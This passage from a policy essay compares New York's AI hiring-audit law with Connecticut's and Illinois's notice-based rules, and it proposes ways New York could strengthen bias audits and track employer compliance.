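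The strongest evidence against this argument is that Connecticut and Illinois have not followed New York in requiring audits. Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on laws such as New York's but requires notices instead of audits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Courts there may consider evidence that a company tested for bias, which gives companies some reason to test voluntarily. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, whether or not the employer intended to discriminate. It requires employers to notify employees about AI but does not require audits to detect discrimination.

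A weak law can also train auditors in the wrong skills. An auditor who spends three years calculating pooled ratios gets faster at it but learns little about testing explanations or observing recruiters. Firms that sell inexpensive audits and the clients that buy them have reason to oppose more demanding rules. In Gujarat, researchers and the regulator had to change the rules of a weak audit system and measure the results in order to improve it.

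New York has completed only part of that process. The Comptroller measured how poorly the law was enforced, and DCWP accepted most of the recommendations, but the audit's scope is still as narrow as before. The city could fix several of the audit's faults without waiting for auditors to gain more experience. It could require separate ratios for each job where there is enough data, ask for results at the threshold the employer actually uses, and collect every report in one public register. It could also require employers that use a tool but consider it exempt to file a short statement explaining why. Researchers could then estimate much better how many employers comply, and DCWP would know which employers to question first.
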